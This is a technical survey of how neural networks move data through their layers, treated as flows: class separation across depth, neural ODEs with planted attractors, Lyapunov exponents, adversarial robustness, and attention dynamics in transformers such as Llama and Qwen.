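Li and Papyan used unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which strengthens the alignment. For convolutional networks it was 0.1, 200 times the value He and Su used. The results hold only near the training images. At the boundary between classes, the singular values did not shrink with depth, so distances there grew exponentially. The fully connected network with the 1/i pattern classified 58.3% of CIFAR10 test images correctly, and a convolutional version classified 88.5%.

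Equal spacing is not the same as D falling by a constant factor. Suppose two classes move in opposite directions by the same distance at every block, while the spread within each class stays constant. After k blocks the means are k times as far apart as after one, so D is proportional to 1/k². It falls by a factor of 4 from the first block to the second, but only by 1.21 from the tenth to the eleventh. In the idealised case above, the spread within classes also grows, so D stops falling once the class means differ only along the stretched direction.

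### The cheapest way to move the data

Why would training produce straight, even paths? One proposed answer is that networks move their data as economically as possible. Gai and Zhang (2021), in *A Mathematical Principle of Deep Learning*, describe this with optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution of points into another at the lowest cost. If a map T sends each point x to T(x), the cost is the average of

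|x − T(x)|².

Suppose points at 0 and 1 must move to 2 and 3, in either order. Sending 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 gives an average squared distance of (4 + 4)/2 = 4. Sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5, although the total distance is the same. The plan with the smaller average keeps the points in order. In any number of dimensions, the plan with the smallest average squared distance moves each point in a straight line at constant speed, and no two points collide on the way. The square root of that smallest average is called the Wasserstein distance, and the moving points trace a geodesic, or shortest path, in the space of distributions.

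The penalty is also smaller when the movement is spread over many layers. If the penalty is the sum of each block's squared displacement, moving a point by 1 in a single block gives a penalty of 1, while moving it by 0.1 in each of ten blocks gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

Weight decay comes in because small weights limit how far a residual block can move a point. If the block adds W₂ReLU(W₁ReLU(x)), the length of this change is at most

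½(|W₁|² + |W₂|²) |x|,

where |W|² is the sum of the squared entries of W. Weight decay penalises exactly these sums. Gai and Zhang conclude that it pushes a network towards the geodesic. They report that data paths tend to be straight in both plain and residual networks, that residual networks come closer to optimal transport, and that both properties go with better performance.

The argument from weight decay has gaps. Weight decay lowers an upper limit on how far points move, but this does not ensure that they follow the optimal transport plan. The argument fails for plain layers, because a plain layer with zero weights sends every point to the origin, whereas a residual block with zero weights leaves every point where it is. Training also determines the final distribution, so even a perfect geodesic is only the shortest path to that distribution.

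Optimal transport ignores the labels. On a line it preserves the order of the points, as a flow does, so it cannot separate the one-dimensional version of the disc and the ring. A classifier has to depart from the optimal transport map whenever that map keeps the classes mixed. Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2020), in *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by looking for the network that moves the data least among those that solve the task. In their experiments, ordinary training already favoured small displacements, and networks with smaller displacements tended to generalise better. When they added the transport cost to the training objective, the resulting networks generalised well even from little data.

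Li and Papyan give a cleaner derivation of equal effort for a simplified two-class model, in which training optimizes the Jacobians directly, with a penalty on their squared size. If two blocks have to stretch a gap by a factor of 4, each can double it, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, or one block can do all the stretching, for a penalty of 3² = 9. At the optimum, all blocks stretch by the same factor in the same direction. This model describes the boundary between the classes, where Li and Papyan did observe exponential growth. It also assumes that stretching is all the network has to do.

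### Classes that form late

Other researchers have found that most of the change happens in a few layers. In the doctoral thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) estimates the density of data around each point from the distance to its nearest neighbours, finds the peaks in this density, and checks which classes the images around each peak belong to. Doimo and colleagues first published the analysis in 2020 as *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*.

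ResNet152, a 152-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, had removed the groupings present in the input by layer 34, and all the images formed a single peak. At layer 97 there were two peaks, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for the individual classes appeared only around layer 140. Doimo stresses that one would expect a more gradual process in such a deep network. The process was more gradual in a Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design to images, and peaks appeared by the middle of the network.

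This is the clearest evidence against a steady flow, and it comes from a residual network much larger than the ones He and Su or Li and Papyan studied.

### Classes that separate early

Masarczyk and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Tunnel Effect* (2023). They found that deep image classifiers split into two parts. The first layers make the classes linearly separable, and the remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, compress the representation while adding very little accuracy. The tunnel also makes the representation less useful for images unlike those in the training set.

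A similar curve can arise in networks trained without labels. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* describes networks whose layers learn by a local rule modelled on the brain. In these networks, linear probe accuracy rose with depth and then gradually levelled off.

A single ReLU layer can be enough to separate two classes. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) includes a simple sufficient condition, which is that for every point of class B, some neuron is zero on all of class A and positive at that point. The sum of these neurons' outputs is then zero on A and positive on B, so a flat boundary can separate the classes. Four neurons are enough for the disc and the ring. They correspond to the sides of a square around the disc, each at a distance of 0.4 from the centre, and each neuron is positive beyond its side.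 Every point of the ring lies outside the square, so at least one neuron is positive there. With enough neurons, even random weights can work, and *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) studies this case.

### Why the measures disagree

A network can separate the classes in its early layers and form clusters only in its late ones. Suppose every point has 101 coordinates. The first is close to 1 for class A and close to −1 for class B, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 100 are random noise unrelated to the class, with a standard deviation of 1. A single cut on the first coordinate separates the classes almost perfectly, and D is only 0.04. But the squared distance between two points averages about 200 within a class and 204 between classes, and it varies by about 28 from pair to pair. A point's nearest neighbours are therefore a mixture of both classes,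 and the density has no separate peaks.

Now suppose a layer divides the 100 noisy coordinates by 10. The squared distance between two points is then typically about 2 (± 0.3) within a class and about 6 (± 1.2) between classes. Two clear clusters appear in a single layer, while D and the accuracy of the best linear cut stay the same. The decisive layer would appear much earlier with a linear probe than with Doimo's method.

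D can also keep falling after linear separability has reached its maximum. If each layer halves the spread of two classes that are already separable and leaves their means in place, D falls by a factor of 4 per layer while the accuracy stays at 100%. He and Su's law could therefore hold both in a tunnel and in a network where every layer helps to separate the classes.

Li and Papyan's findings fit the same pattern, since their aligned blocks amplify a separation that earlier blocks have produced. Linear probes and direct separability scores are the relevant measures of how classes become linearly separable, and the layers to study are those before these measures level off. The most regular motion may occur in later layers, where there is less change in separability to explain.

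Some findings still conflict despite these distinctions. He and Su's factor ρ depends on a network's total depth, while Schilling and colleagues found the same curve at every depth. The two groups used similar measures but trained their networks differently, and He and Su chose their learning rates to fit the law.

### What makes separation even or uneven

Later work suggests that whether the law holds depends heavily on the training settings. In *A spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) measured the same kind of ratio in networks trained with different amounts of nonlinearity and noise (randomness in training, such as switching off random neurons). Many of these networks did not follow the law. Depending on the combination of noise and nonlinearity, either the shallow layers separated the classes most, the deep layers did, or all layers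 contributed equally.

They explain this by comparing a network to a row of blocks joined by springs. Each spring stands for a layer, and its extension stands for the separation that layer adds. Friction stands for nonlinearity. If someone pulls one end of the row across a rough floor, the springs nearest that end stretch most because they drag all the blocks behind them. Shaking the row loosens the blocks and evens out the springs' extension. The University of Basel's *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks* compares this to a folding ruler, which opens evenly if one pulls it fast and shakes it a little.

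The comparison reproduces the observed patterns without deriving them from a network's equations. It helps explain why He and Su could find a good fit by trying several learning rates, since the learning rate affects how noisy training is. Shi and colleagues also found that the networks with the most even separation had the best test accuracy, which agrees with He and Su's experiment with frozen layers. The same architecture can therefore separate its classes early, late or evenly, so a skip connection alone does not guarantee the steady progress that the flow picture suggests.

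## What can be read from a learned vector field

A neural ODE has a vector field by construction, whether or not ordinary networks behave like flows, and anyone with the weights can compute the velocity at any point. If vector fields can help people understand classifiers, they should help with neural ODEs first. People read these fields by following trajectories, finding the points where motion stops, and measuring how strongly the flow stretches the space around each input.

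### A field small enough to read completely

On the number line, take the field

dx/dt = x − x³.

The velocity is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Every positive starting point moves towards 1, and every negative one towards −1. If the sign of the final position determines the class, the decision boundary is at 0.

Points with zero velocity are called equilibria or fixed points. The equilibria at 1 and −1 are attractors, because nearby points move towards them. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that end up there, so the two basins are the positive and the negative numbers. The derivative of the velocity, 1 − 3x², shows whether an equilibrium is stable without the need to follow any trajectory. At 1 and −1 it is −2, so a small displacement shrinks like e^(−2t). At 0 it is 1, so a small displacement grows like e^t.

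The usual measure of stretching is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Let J be the Jacobian of the flow map for time T. Its largest singular value σ₁ is the greatest factor by which the flow stretches a tiny displacement of the starting point. The exponent is

λ = (1/T) ln σ₁(J).

For the linear field with velocity (u, −2v) at the point (u, v), the flow over time T multiplies u by e^T and v by e^(−2T). Its largest singular value is e^T, so λ = 1 at every point. A nonlinear field can stretch some places more than others, as the table shows for the field x − x³ after three units of time.

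| Starting point | Final position | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | −1.31 |
| 1 | 1 | −2.00 |

The exponent is highest at the decision boundary, where neighbouring points flow to different attractors, and negative where the flow brings points closer together. However, whether the exponent peaks at the boundary depends on the last layer. If that layer's threshold is 1/2 instead of 0, the boundary moves to a starting point of about 0.03, while the exponent still peaks at a starting point of 0.

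### Planting an equilibrium for each class

In most neural ODEs the attractors, if there are any, lie wherever training puts them. Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, choose one equilibrium for each class in advance. An input is the starting point, and the model assigns it to the class whose equilibrium is nearest at time T. Their field is

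dx/dt = −x + A₁f(A₂x + b₂) + b₁,

where f applies an activation function to each coordinate. For the velocity to be zero at a chosen point p, the weights must satisfy

A₁s = p − b₁, with s = f(A₂p + b₂).

Each class contributes one such equation, linear in A₁. If there are more hidden units than classes and the vectors s are linearly independent, infinitely many matrices A₁ satisfy every equation. Pacifico and colleagues compute one solution and add W(I − P), where P projects onto the span of the vectors s. The added term sends every s to zero, so training can change W freely without moving the equilibria.

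Planting an equilibrium doesn't make it attract anything. For that, Pacifico and colleagues examine the Jacobian of the velocity, which at an equilibrium is

−I + A₁DA₂,

where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the activation function. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, small displacements die out and the equilibrium is an attractor. One eigenvalue with a positive real part is enough to make it unstable.

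Training can make the equilibria stable even when the objective does not include their eigenvalues. On Fashion-MNIST, the flow runs in the 784-dimensional space of pixels, so the ten equilibria have 7,840 eigenvalues in all. One run deliberately started with every eigenvalue's real part positive, and after 80 passes through the data, all the real parts were negative. The objective was the squared distance between each point's final position and the equilibrium of its class, and an unstable equilibrium increases that distance by pushing points away.

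The table compares the method with ordinary networks that have exactly the same number of weights.

| Data set | Planted flow | Ordinary network | Computation per image, planted flow relative to ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.2% | 89.5% | 43 times |
| CIFAR10 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 1.2 times |

The Fashion-MNIST figures are for a flow stopped after 43 of its 80 steps, which hardly affects accuracy. On CIFAR10, the flow model needs only a little more computation than the ordinary network because both do most of their computation in the same convolutional network, which turns each image into 320 numbers before the flow begins. Pacifico and colleagues say that their classifier matches an ordinary network's accuracy but needs more computation, and they offer it for its interpretability.

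### Watching the label change

With planted equilibria, a point's provisional label at any moment is given by the equilibrium nearest to it, so the label can be tracked over time. Pacifico and colleagues tracked these labels for two interleaved spirals in the plane, where their model classified 92.2% of the test points correctly. For 36% of the test points, the provisional label never changed. The median time of the last change was 0.12, a tenth of the total time of 1.2, but 5.3% of the points settled on a label only in the last quarter of the total time.

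Some points started nearest to the correct equilibrium, moved nearer to the wrong one, and then came back. About 8% of test points switched between correct and wrong at least twice. When the spirals wound around each other twice instead of once, the share rose to 40%, and accuracy was slightly higher at 93.9%.

These switches describe the geometry of a point's route and are not evidence of hesitation. A point deep inside a spiral has to go around the other class and may pass close to that class's equilibrium. The model uses only the final position, and nothing in training rewards a correct label on the way. The switches do show where stopping early would change the answer.

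The slides for *LyaNet*, by Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, treat such detours as a defect. They show a neural ODE with a two-dimensional state whose trajectories often flow in the wrong direction before they reach a class, and they associate this with fragile solutions and poor generalisation. *LyaNet* trains the field so that a measure of error falls all along each trajectory. That would make trajectories easier to read, but a detour can be the only way to separate tangled classes in a low-dimensional space.

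The eigenvalues help explain when a label becomes secure. At one equilibrium of the single-turn spirals they are −0.67 and −11.11, so displacements in one direction vanish almost at once, while those in the other are still 45% of their original size after 1.2 units of time. Most points have the right label by then, though they have not reached the equilibrium. Running the flow past the training time is a simple test of whether the label will last. On the double spirals, accuracy was the same at time 30 as at the training time of 2.4. In some Fashion-MNIST models with equilibria placed very far from the data, points passed close enough to an unstable equilibrium to get the right label at time T, then moved away from it.

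### An attractor nobody planted

Pacifico and colleagues also tried a disc inside a ring, with both equilibria outside the ring. The planar model classified 93.4% of the test points correctly, but no disc point in the test set came within 0.3 of its planted equilibrium. The vector field shows that the disc points spiralled into another attractor, which training had created inside the disc, while the ring flowed around them to its own equilibrium. The disc points got the right label only because the unplanned attractor was on the correct side of the line halfway between the two planted equilibria.

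The researchers then moved the disc's equilibrium further away, so that all the data started on the wrong side of the halfway line. Accuracy fell to 77.6% and varied widely between runs. With the equilibria in their original places and a third coordinate that started at zero, the disc passed beneath the ring. Accuracy was 99.5%, and 94% of the disc's points ended within 0.3 of their equilibrium.

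This is the best example of what reading a field can add to an accuracy score. Reading the field revealed that the model used a different mechanism from the intended one, and it let the researchers predict a change that would break the model. The eigenvalue test would have missed the problem because it describes only the neighbourhood of a known equilibrium. It doesn't show whether any data reach that equilibrium or whether other attractors exist.

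### Where the flow stretches most

In a 2026 experiment, researchers computed finite-time Lyapunov exponents for two planar neural ODEs trained on 4,000 points in two half-moons. One model used a single fixed field for all ten units of time, and the other switched between five simpler fields, each active for two units. Both separated the half-moons almost perfectly. In both models, the starting points with high exponents formed a ridge that followed the curved boundary between the classes. The ridge and the boundary did not coincide exactly, because the exponents depend only on the flow, while the boundary also depends on the last layer.

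The exponents over shorter periods indicate when the separation happens. In the model with a fixed field, the largest values came early, and the ridge had taken the curved shape of the boundary by about half the total time. In the model with five fields, the first field accounted for most of the straightening of the half-moons. In both models, the later motion mainly moved the classes further apart, much as Li and Papyan's aligned blocks widened a gap that earlier blocks had opened.

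The exponents also distinguish models that classify inputs similarly. At the ridge, the fixed field stretched space in every direction, while the five fields stretched it across the boundary and squeezed it along the boundary. So a ridge can show where the boundary is without showing how the flow produces it.

### When the ridge misses the boundary

A flow can classify well without a ridge. If the classes are already linearly separable, the flow can leave every point where it is, and the last layer can separate the classes by itself. The exponent is then 0 everywhere, including on the boundary.

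Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out when ridges and boundaries agree, for classifiers in general. Their basic case is two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of the same width. Let r be an input's signed distance from the best boundary. The ideal probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), where α is larger for clouds that are further apart or narrower. The map from the input to this probability stretches space by

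(α/4) sech²(αr/2),

which has its peak exactly on the boundary. With α = 2, the factor is 0.5 on the boundary and about 0.035 at a distance of 2.

But the network computes this probability from the score αr, which stretches space by the same factor α everywhere. So when the network is trained with cross-entropy, the most common loss for classifiers, the ridge appears only in the final conversion from scores to probabilities. If the network learns to output −1 and 1 by minimising squared error, the ideal score is tanh(αr/2), which also has a ridge, because a score that has to be nearly constant within each class can change quickly only between the classes. The half-moon experiment used squared error, which may be one reason its ridges were so clear.

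In hidden layers the ridge may even be in the wrong place. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden coordinates,

tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)),

where the last layer uses only the first. The boundary is at x₁ = 0, where the hidden layer stretches space by a factor of 1.01. At x₁ = 1 the factor is 2.04, but most of this stretching is in the coordinate that the last layer ignores.

The same problem occurred in a small plain network trained on half-moons. For 19.2% of the test points, the hidden layers stretched space more at the point itself than at the nearest point on the boundary. Further training with a penalty on this misplaced stretching reduced the share to 0.12% and left accuracy nearly unchanged. With three classes, even the probabilities can be misleading, because near the place where all three meet, the boundary between two classes can have less stretching than the points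 on either side.

### Stretching and adversarial examples

If a flow stretches space strongly around an input, a small change to the input can greatly change where it ends up. Penalizing this stretching may therefore make neural ODEs more robust to adversarial examples. In the half-moon experiment, the researchers penalized exponents above 0.05. When the penalty covered all ten units of time, the trajectories became shorter, but the last layer compensated and the boundary hardly changed. When it covered only the first two units for the fixed field, or the first six for the five fields, the band of inputs with predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 became wider.

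A wider band means fewer confident mistakes near the boundary, but it doesn't necessarily put the boundary further from the data. An attacker who only needs to change the label may therefore succeed with as small a perturbation as before. Accuracy under attack is a more direct test of robustness than the width of the band.

Some early studies found neural ODEs more robust than ordinary residual networks without special training. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) recounts a possible explanation. Trajectories cannot cross, so one that starts between two others stays between them. This argument works only in one dimension, and even there the outer trajectories can end up far apart. Under the field x − x³, trajectories that start at −0.01 and 0.01 reach −0.97 and 0.97 after six units of time.

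Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, traced much of the apparent robustness of neural ODEs to the solver. They attacked CIFAR10 classifiers by repeatedly making small changes to the image along the gradient of the loss. An ordinary neural ODE with an adaptive solver, which varies its step size, kept 42.7% accuracy after 20 attack steps but only 13.1% after 1,000. With a fixed solver step size, accuracy was 0% after 20 attack steps, even though the model classified 87% of unaltered images correctly. The adaptive solver had disturbed the gradients that the attack relied on, but this did not hinder attacks that depended less on them.

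De Marinis and colleagues limit the stretching itself. In their models, the flow of

dx/dt = σ(Ax + b)

moves 64 numbers computed from the image. They calculate a rate δ such that the distance between two points grows by at most e^(δT), which means that no finite-time Lyapunov exponent can exceed δ. After ordinary training, they make the smallest change to A that lowers δ to a chosen value, keep A fixed, and retrain the rest. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. The attack changes each input number by the stated amount, in the direction that increases the loss.

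| Data set | Attack size | No attack: ordinary | No attack: limited | Attack: ordinary | Attack: limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.10 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 14.3 | 61.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 18.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.005 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 37.5 | 51.5 |
| SVHN | 0.010 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 36.0 | 59.7 |

These gains are large, but the table makes the method look better than it is. De Marinis and colleagues chose the best δ separately for each attack size, so the figures with and without an attack may come from different models. The limited models also had a second round of training. The attacks took a single step, while those that exposed the problem in the work of Huang and colleagues took 20 or more. However, the bound on stretching is a mathematical property of the field and cannot result from disturbed gradients.

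A flow can also be too stable to classify accurately. De Marinis and colleagues compared their method with a neural ODE designed never to increase the distance between two points. That neural ODE kept 55.6% accuracy under the same MNIST attack, but classified only 90.2% of the unaltered images correctly.

### Reading a field in hundreds of dimensions

One picture can show the whole field in two dimensions, as in the plots of Vieira and colleagues. Nobody can draw the field or its basins in 784 dimensions, and a two-dimensional projection can mislead because trajectories that never meet may appear to cross.

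Trajectories remain useful if one plots a few well-chosen numbers over time. For a flow with ten planted equilibria, plotting the distance to each gives ten curves per input, in any number of dimensions. In *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks*, King, Saebo and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for simulated networks of coupled oscillators, which reach up to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST. They assign a group of oscillators to each digit and plot each group's average state over time. In one example, the curves for 3 and 6 gradually separate. Such curves show when one class pulls ahead of another, but they do not show the geometry that made the spirals easy to understand.

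Planted equilibria also scale well, since computing 784 eigenvalues is routine. Finding unplanned attractors is harder. One can run the flow for a long time from every test image and check whether any settle away from the planted points, but this explores only the parts of the space that the test images reach. Knowing that an image is in the right basin also doesn't show how close it is to the basin's edge.

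One can also compute the exponent at a single image. But the ridge is now a surface with hundreds of dimensions, so one can only sample it, for example by computing exponents along a straight line between two images.

### Which features decided the matter

Pacifico and colleagues use the term dynamical interpretability to mean that people can study how a trained classifier works by examining its trajectories, velocities, equilibria, stability and basins, without working out what every neuron contributes. They contrast this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a prediction. They add that a model with a learned vector field is not automatically transparent.

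The definition does not cover which features of the input led to the label, which many users would ask first. A trajectory alone cannot show this. Suppose a first layer adds two measurements, a and b, and the field x − x³ then moves the point that starts at x = a + b. The inputs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) both start at 0.4 and follow the same trajectory toward 1, although a contributed most of the starting value in the first case and b in the second. The first layer discarded the separate values of a and b before the flow began.

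The CIFAR10 model of Pacifico and colleagues has the same limitation on a larger scale, since 91% of its weights are in the convolutional network that computes the flow's starting points. That network may already make the classes nearly separable. A linear probe on the starting points would show how much of the separation is left to the flow.

On Fashion-MNIST, the flow starts from the pixels, so every point on a trajectory is an image. Each equilibrium is a block of about 78 equally bright pixels on a blank background. Viewing a trajectory would show a picture of a shirt turning into the block that represents shirts, but not whether the collar or the sleeves determined the classification.

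Stretching comes closer to an answer, because the Jacobian that gives the exponent also gives the direction in which a small change to the input has the greatest effect. For an image, this direction is a pattern of pixels. In the Gaussian examples of Panahi and colleagues, it points straight across the boundary. But the direction describes what would change the outcome, which may differ from what produced it. In a hidden layer, it may also concern something the last layer ignores. Finding this direction doesn't require a vector field, because any differentiable network has such a Jacobian.

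One can find out which features mattered by changing them one at a time and running the flow again. Changing features this way works for any classifier, but with a flow one can also see when the altered input leaves the original trajectory and whether it ends in another basin.

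## Whether the picture carries over to language models

A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the last token's final representation. The texts "he walked the" and "she opened the" end in the same token. If that token's representation followed a fixed vector field, as an image does in a neural ODE, it would finish in the same place both times, and the model would make the same prediction for both texts.

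### Tokens that move each other

A transformer escapes this problem because the tokens of a text affect each other's movement. It keeps one representation xᵢ for each token i, and each layer contains two residual blocks. The first, attention, adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(β Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ).

Q, K and V are learned matrices. The weights Aᵢⱼ sum to 1 over j, and a larger β concentrates them on the tokens that match best. The second block, the feedforward layer, adds a change that depends only on xᵢ.

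If there is a flow, it moves all of a text's tokens together. A text of 100 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each is a single point in a space of 409,600 dimensions, and the rule that trajectories never cross applies in that space. One token's path is only a projection of the full trajectory, and projections can cross. The last tokens of two different texts can start at the same point and separate, or start at different points and end at the same one. The rest of the text acts somewhat like the extra coordinates of an augmented flow, except that these coordinates start as token embeddings instead of zeros.

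Models that generate text also use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With this mask, even two tokens of the same text can pass through each other. Suppose three tokens lie on a circle at angles of 0, 1 and 0.9 radians, and each moves towards the plain average of the tokens it can attend to. The first stays still. The second moves towards the first at a speed of 0.42. The third, which is also pulled back towards the second, moves towards the first at only 0.23. After about 0.6 units of time, the second overtakes the third.

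Each layer has its own weights, so the field also changes with depth. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, prove that a masked transformer approaches a flow if its steps shrink and its layer weights converge to a limiting function of depth. Trained models need not meet this condition. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes "vertical" trajectories through the layers from "horizontal" ones, which follow the newest token at a fixed layer while the model generates text. Only the vertical trajectories correspond to the flows discussed so far.

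### A region for each next token

The last layer of a language model is linear, as in an image classifier. It gives each possible next token t the score w_t · h + b_t, where h is the final representation of the last token. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) describes how this divides the final space into regions, one for each token that can score highest. The classes are sets of contexts. "He walked the" and "she fed her" are in the same class if "dog" comes next in both.

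The number of classes is not an obstacle in itself. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and even a plane has room for that many regions. If the arrows w_t have equal length and point in evenly spaced directions, each token scores highest in a wedge about 0.007 degrees wide. Thousands of dimensions give the regions far more room.

The classes also overlap, which is a bigger difference from image classification. "He walked the" can precede "dog" in one document and "streets" in another, so no representation can put every context in the region of the token that followed it. Training instead rewards accurate probabilities, so the layers should move each context to a point where flat cuts give the right ones. A context with two likely continuations, for example, should finish near the boundary between their regions, at a distance that gives each the right probability.

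### Attention as attraction

The best-developed theory of transformers as flows comes from Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*. They treat tokens as particles on a sphere of radius 1 that attract each other:

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ), where Aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ).

Pᵢ removes the part of the velocity along xᵢ, so the token stays on the sphere. This models normalisation, the step transformers use to control the length of their representations.

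Suppose two tokens are at right angles, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1), with β = 1. The first token's attention weights are e/(e + 1) = 0.73 on itself and 0.27 on the other token. The weighted average is (0.73, 0.27), and P₁ removes the part along x₁, leaving a velocity of (0, 0.27). One Euler step of size 1 moves the token to (1, 0.27), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.97, 0.26). By symmetry, the second token reaches (0.26, 0.97). The angle between them falls from 90 to about 60 degrees, whereas the continuous flow would have reduced it to about 55 over the same time.

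If the second token starts at (0, −1) instead, the first token moves down rather than up, even though its own starting vector is the same.

In three or more dimensions, for any β and almost every starting configuration, all the tokens converge to a single point. The proof uses an energy that rises along every trajectory until the tokens stop moving. Every stationary configuration except the single cluster is a saddle, from which almost any small displacement leads away. If all the tokens start in one half of the sphere, they converge exponentially fast. Tokens that start at different points still never meet in finite time, because without a mask all the tokens of a text move in the same field.

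Geshkovski and colleagues use a model that omits the feedforward layers and the mask, and has a single attention computation per layer where real models run several in parallel. For most results they also set Q, K and V to the identity, which leaves no learned weights. The outcome can differ with other weights, and an earlier paper, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), relates the final shape to the eigenvalues of V.

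Their evidence from a trained model comes from passing one Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge v2. The inner products between its tokens moved steadily towards 1 over 24 layers, and moved closer still when they ran the model for 48. ALBERT is an unusually favourable case because all its layers share weights.

### Clusters that last

Complete collapse would make a language model useless, because it would give the same prediction at every position in the text. Results about the tokens' behavior before collapse are therefore more relevant. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* that the tokens can remain near a configuration of several clusters for a time that grows exponentially with β.

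The two-token case shows why. The table gives the speed at which each token moves towards the other.

| Angle between the tokens | β = 1 | β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.086 | 0.081 |
| 90 degrees | 0.269 | 0.00012 |

With β = 9, the close pair merges into a tight cluster almost as quickly as before, while each token of the distant pair takes about 140 units of time to move one degree. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes the later stages for large β, in which the two closest clusters merge while the others hardly move, then the next two closest merge, with long pauses between mergers.

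Similar clusters form under a causal mask. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) reports a simulation in which 200 particles had gathered into seven clusters by time 150, and the clusters barely moved up to time 500. Real models have only a few dozen layers, so these intermediate clusters matter more than the final collapse. The speed of collapse also depends on where normalisation is placed. In a symmetric version of the model, Rigollet finds that the distance from collapse, measured as 1 minus the inner product, shrinks like e^(−2t) if normalisation follows attention but only like 1/t² if it comes first, as in GPT and Llama models.

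The theory explains how tokens within one text cluster, not how contexts with the same next token do. Geshkovski and colleagues connect the two by reading the final distribution of tokens as a distribution over possible next tokens, so that a few clusters mean a few likely outcomes. This connection is weak for models that predict from the last position alone. A model without learned weights also cannot send "he walked the" and "she fed her" to the same region unless their starting vectors happen to lead there.

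### Speed and turning in Llama

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the 4,096 coordinates of its representation before each attention and feedforward block, which gives 64 points per path. The distance between successive points stayed fairly constant in the early layers and rose most steeply in the last third of the network. Direction became steadier with depth, as the angle between successive representations shrank.

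They also found that most coordinates correlate strongly between successive blocks, with values above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. But a residual block copies its input to its output, which produces such correlations by itself. If a block added random noise half as large as the existing variation, the correlation would still be 0.89. So the correlations don't show that the added changes follow a smooth field.

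Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change and counted how many full circles the curve made. The average was 10.74, compared with about zero in a control where they shuffled the order of the layers. They interpret the rotations as structure resembling unstable periodic orbits.

Shuffling is too weak a control because it destroys the path's continuity as well as any real orbit. In a plot of value against rate of change, a point must move right when the rate is positive and left when it is negative, so any fluctuating path, including a random walk, tends to turn clockwise. If a coordinate changes by an independent, normally distributed amount at each block, and the rate of change is the average of the steps before and after, the curve turns by about 64 degrees on average at each of its 62 bends. This adds up to 11 rotations, almost exactly the number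 observed.

### Nearly linear layers

Other researchers have asked whether a simple rule predicts one layer's representation from the previous one. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, tested linear rules on seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 57 subjects, they used 100 exam questions and fitted one matrix to all the layer transitions at once.

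The method comes from Koopman theory, which replaces a nonlinear rule for points with a linear rule for functions of points. For example, the map from x to x² on the positive numbers is nonlinear, but log(x²) = 2 log x, so the logarithm doubles at every step. Kayal and Dashti's main method uses only the coordinates as functions, so it reduces to finding the matrix that best predicts the next representation. The matrix's eigenvectors, called modes, are directions that the fitted dynamics stretch, shrink or rotate.

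In the interior layers the matrix explained about 99% of the next representation. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, the fit was poor at both ends.

| Transition | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

Copying the input also inflates these figures. If a layer adds a change only a tenth as long as its input, predicting no change already explains 99%. Kayal and Dashti ran this baseline on five subjects and got an average relative error of 0.245, which the fitted matrix reduced to 0.190. In squared terms, the matrix accounts for roughly 40% of what the layers add. They also cite a 2024 study by Razzhigaev and colleagues, who found a similarity of about 0.99 between adjacent layers after the best linear alignment. This figure also compares whole representations rather than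 the added changes.

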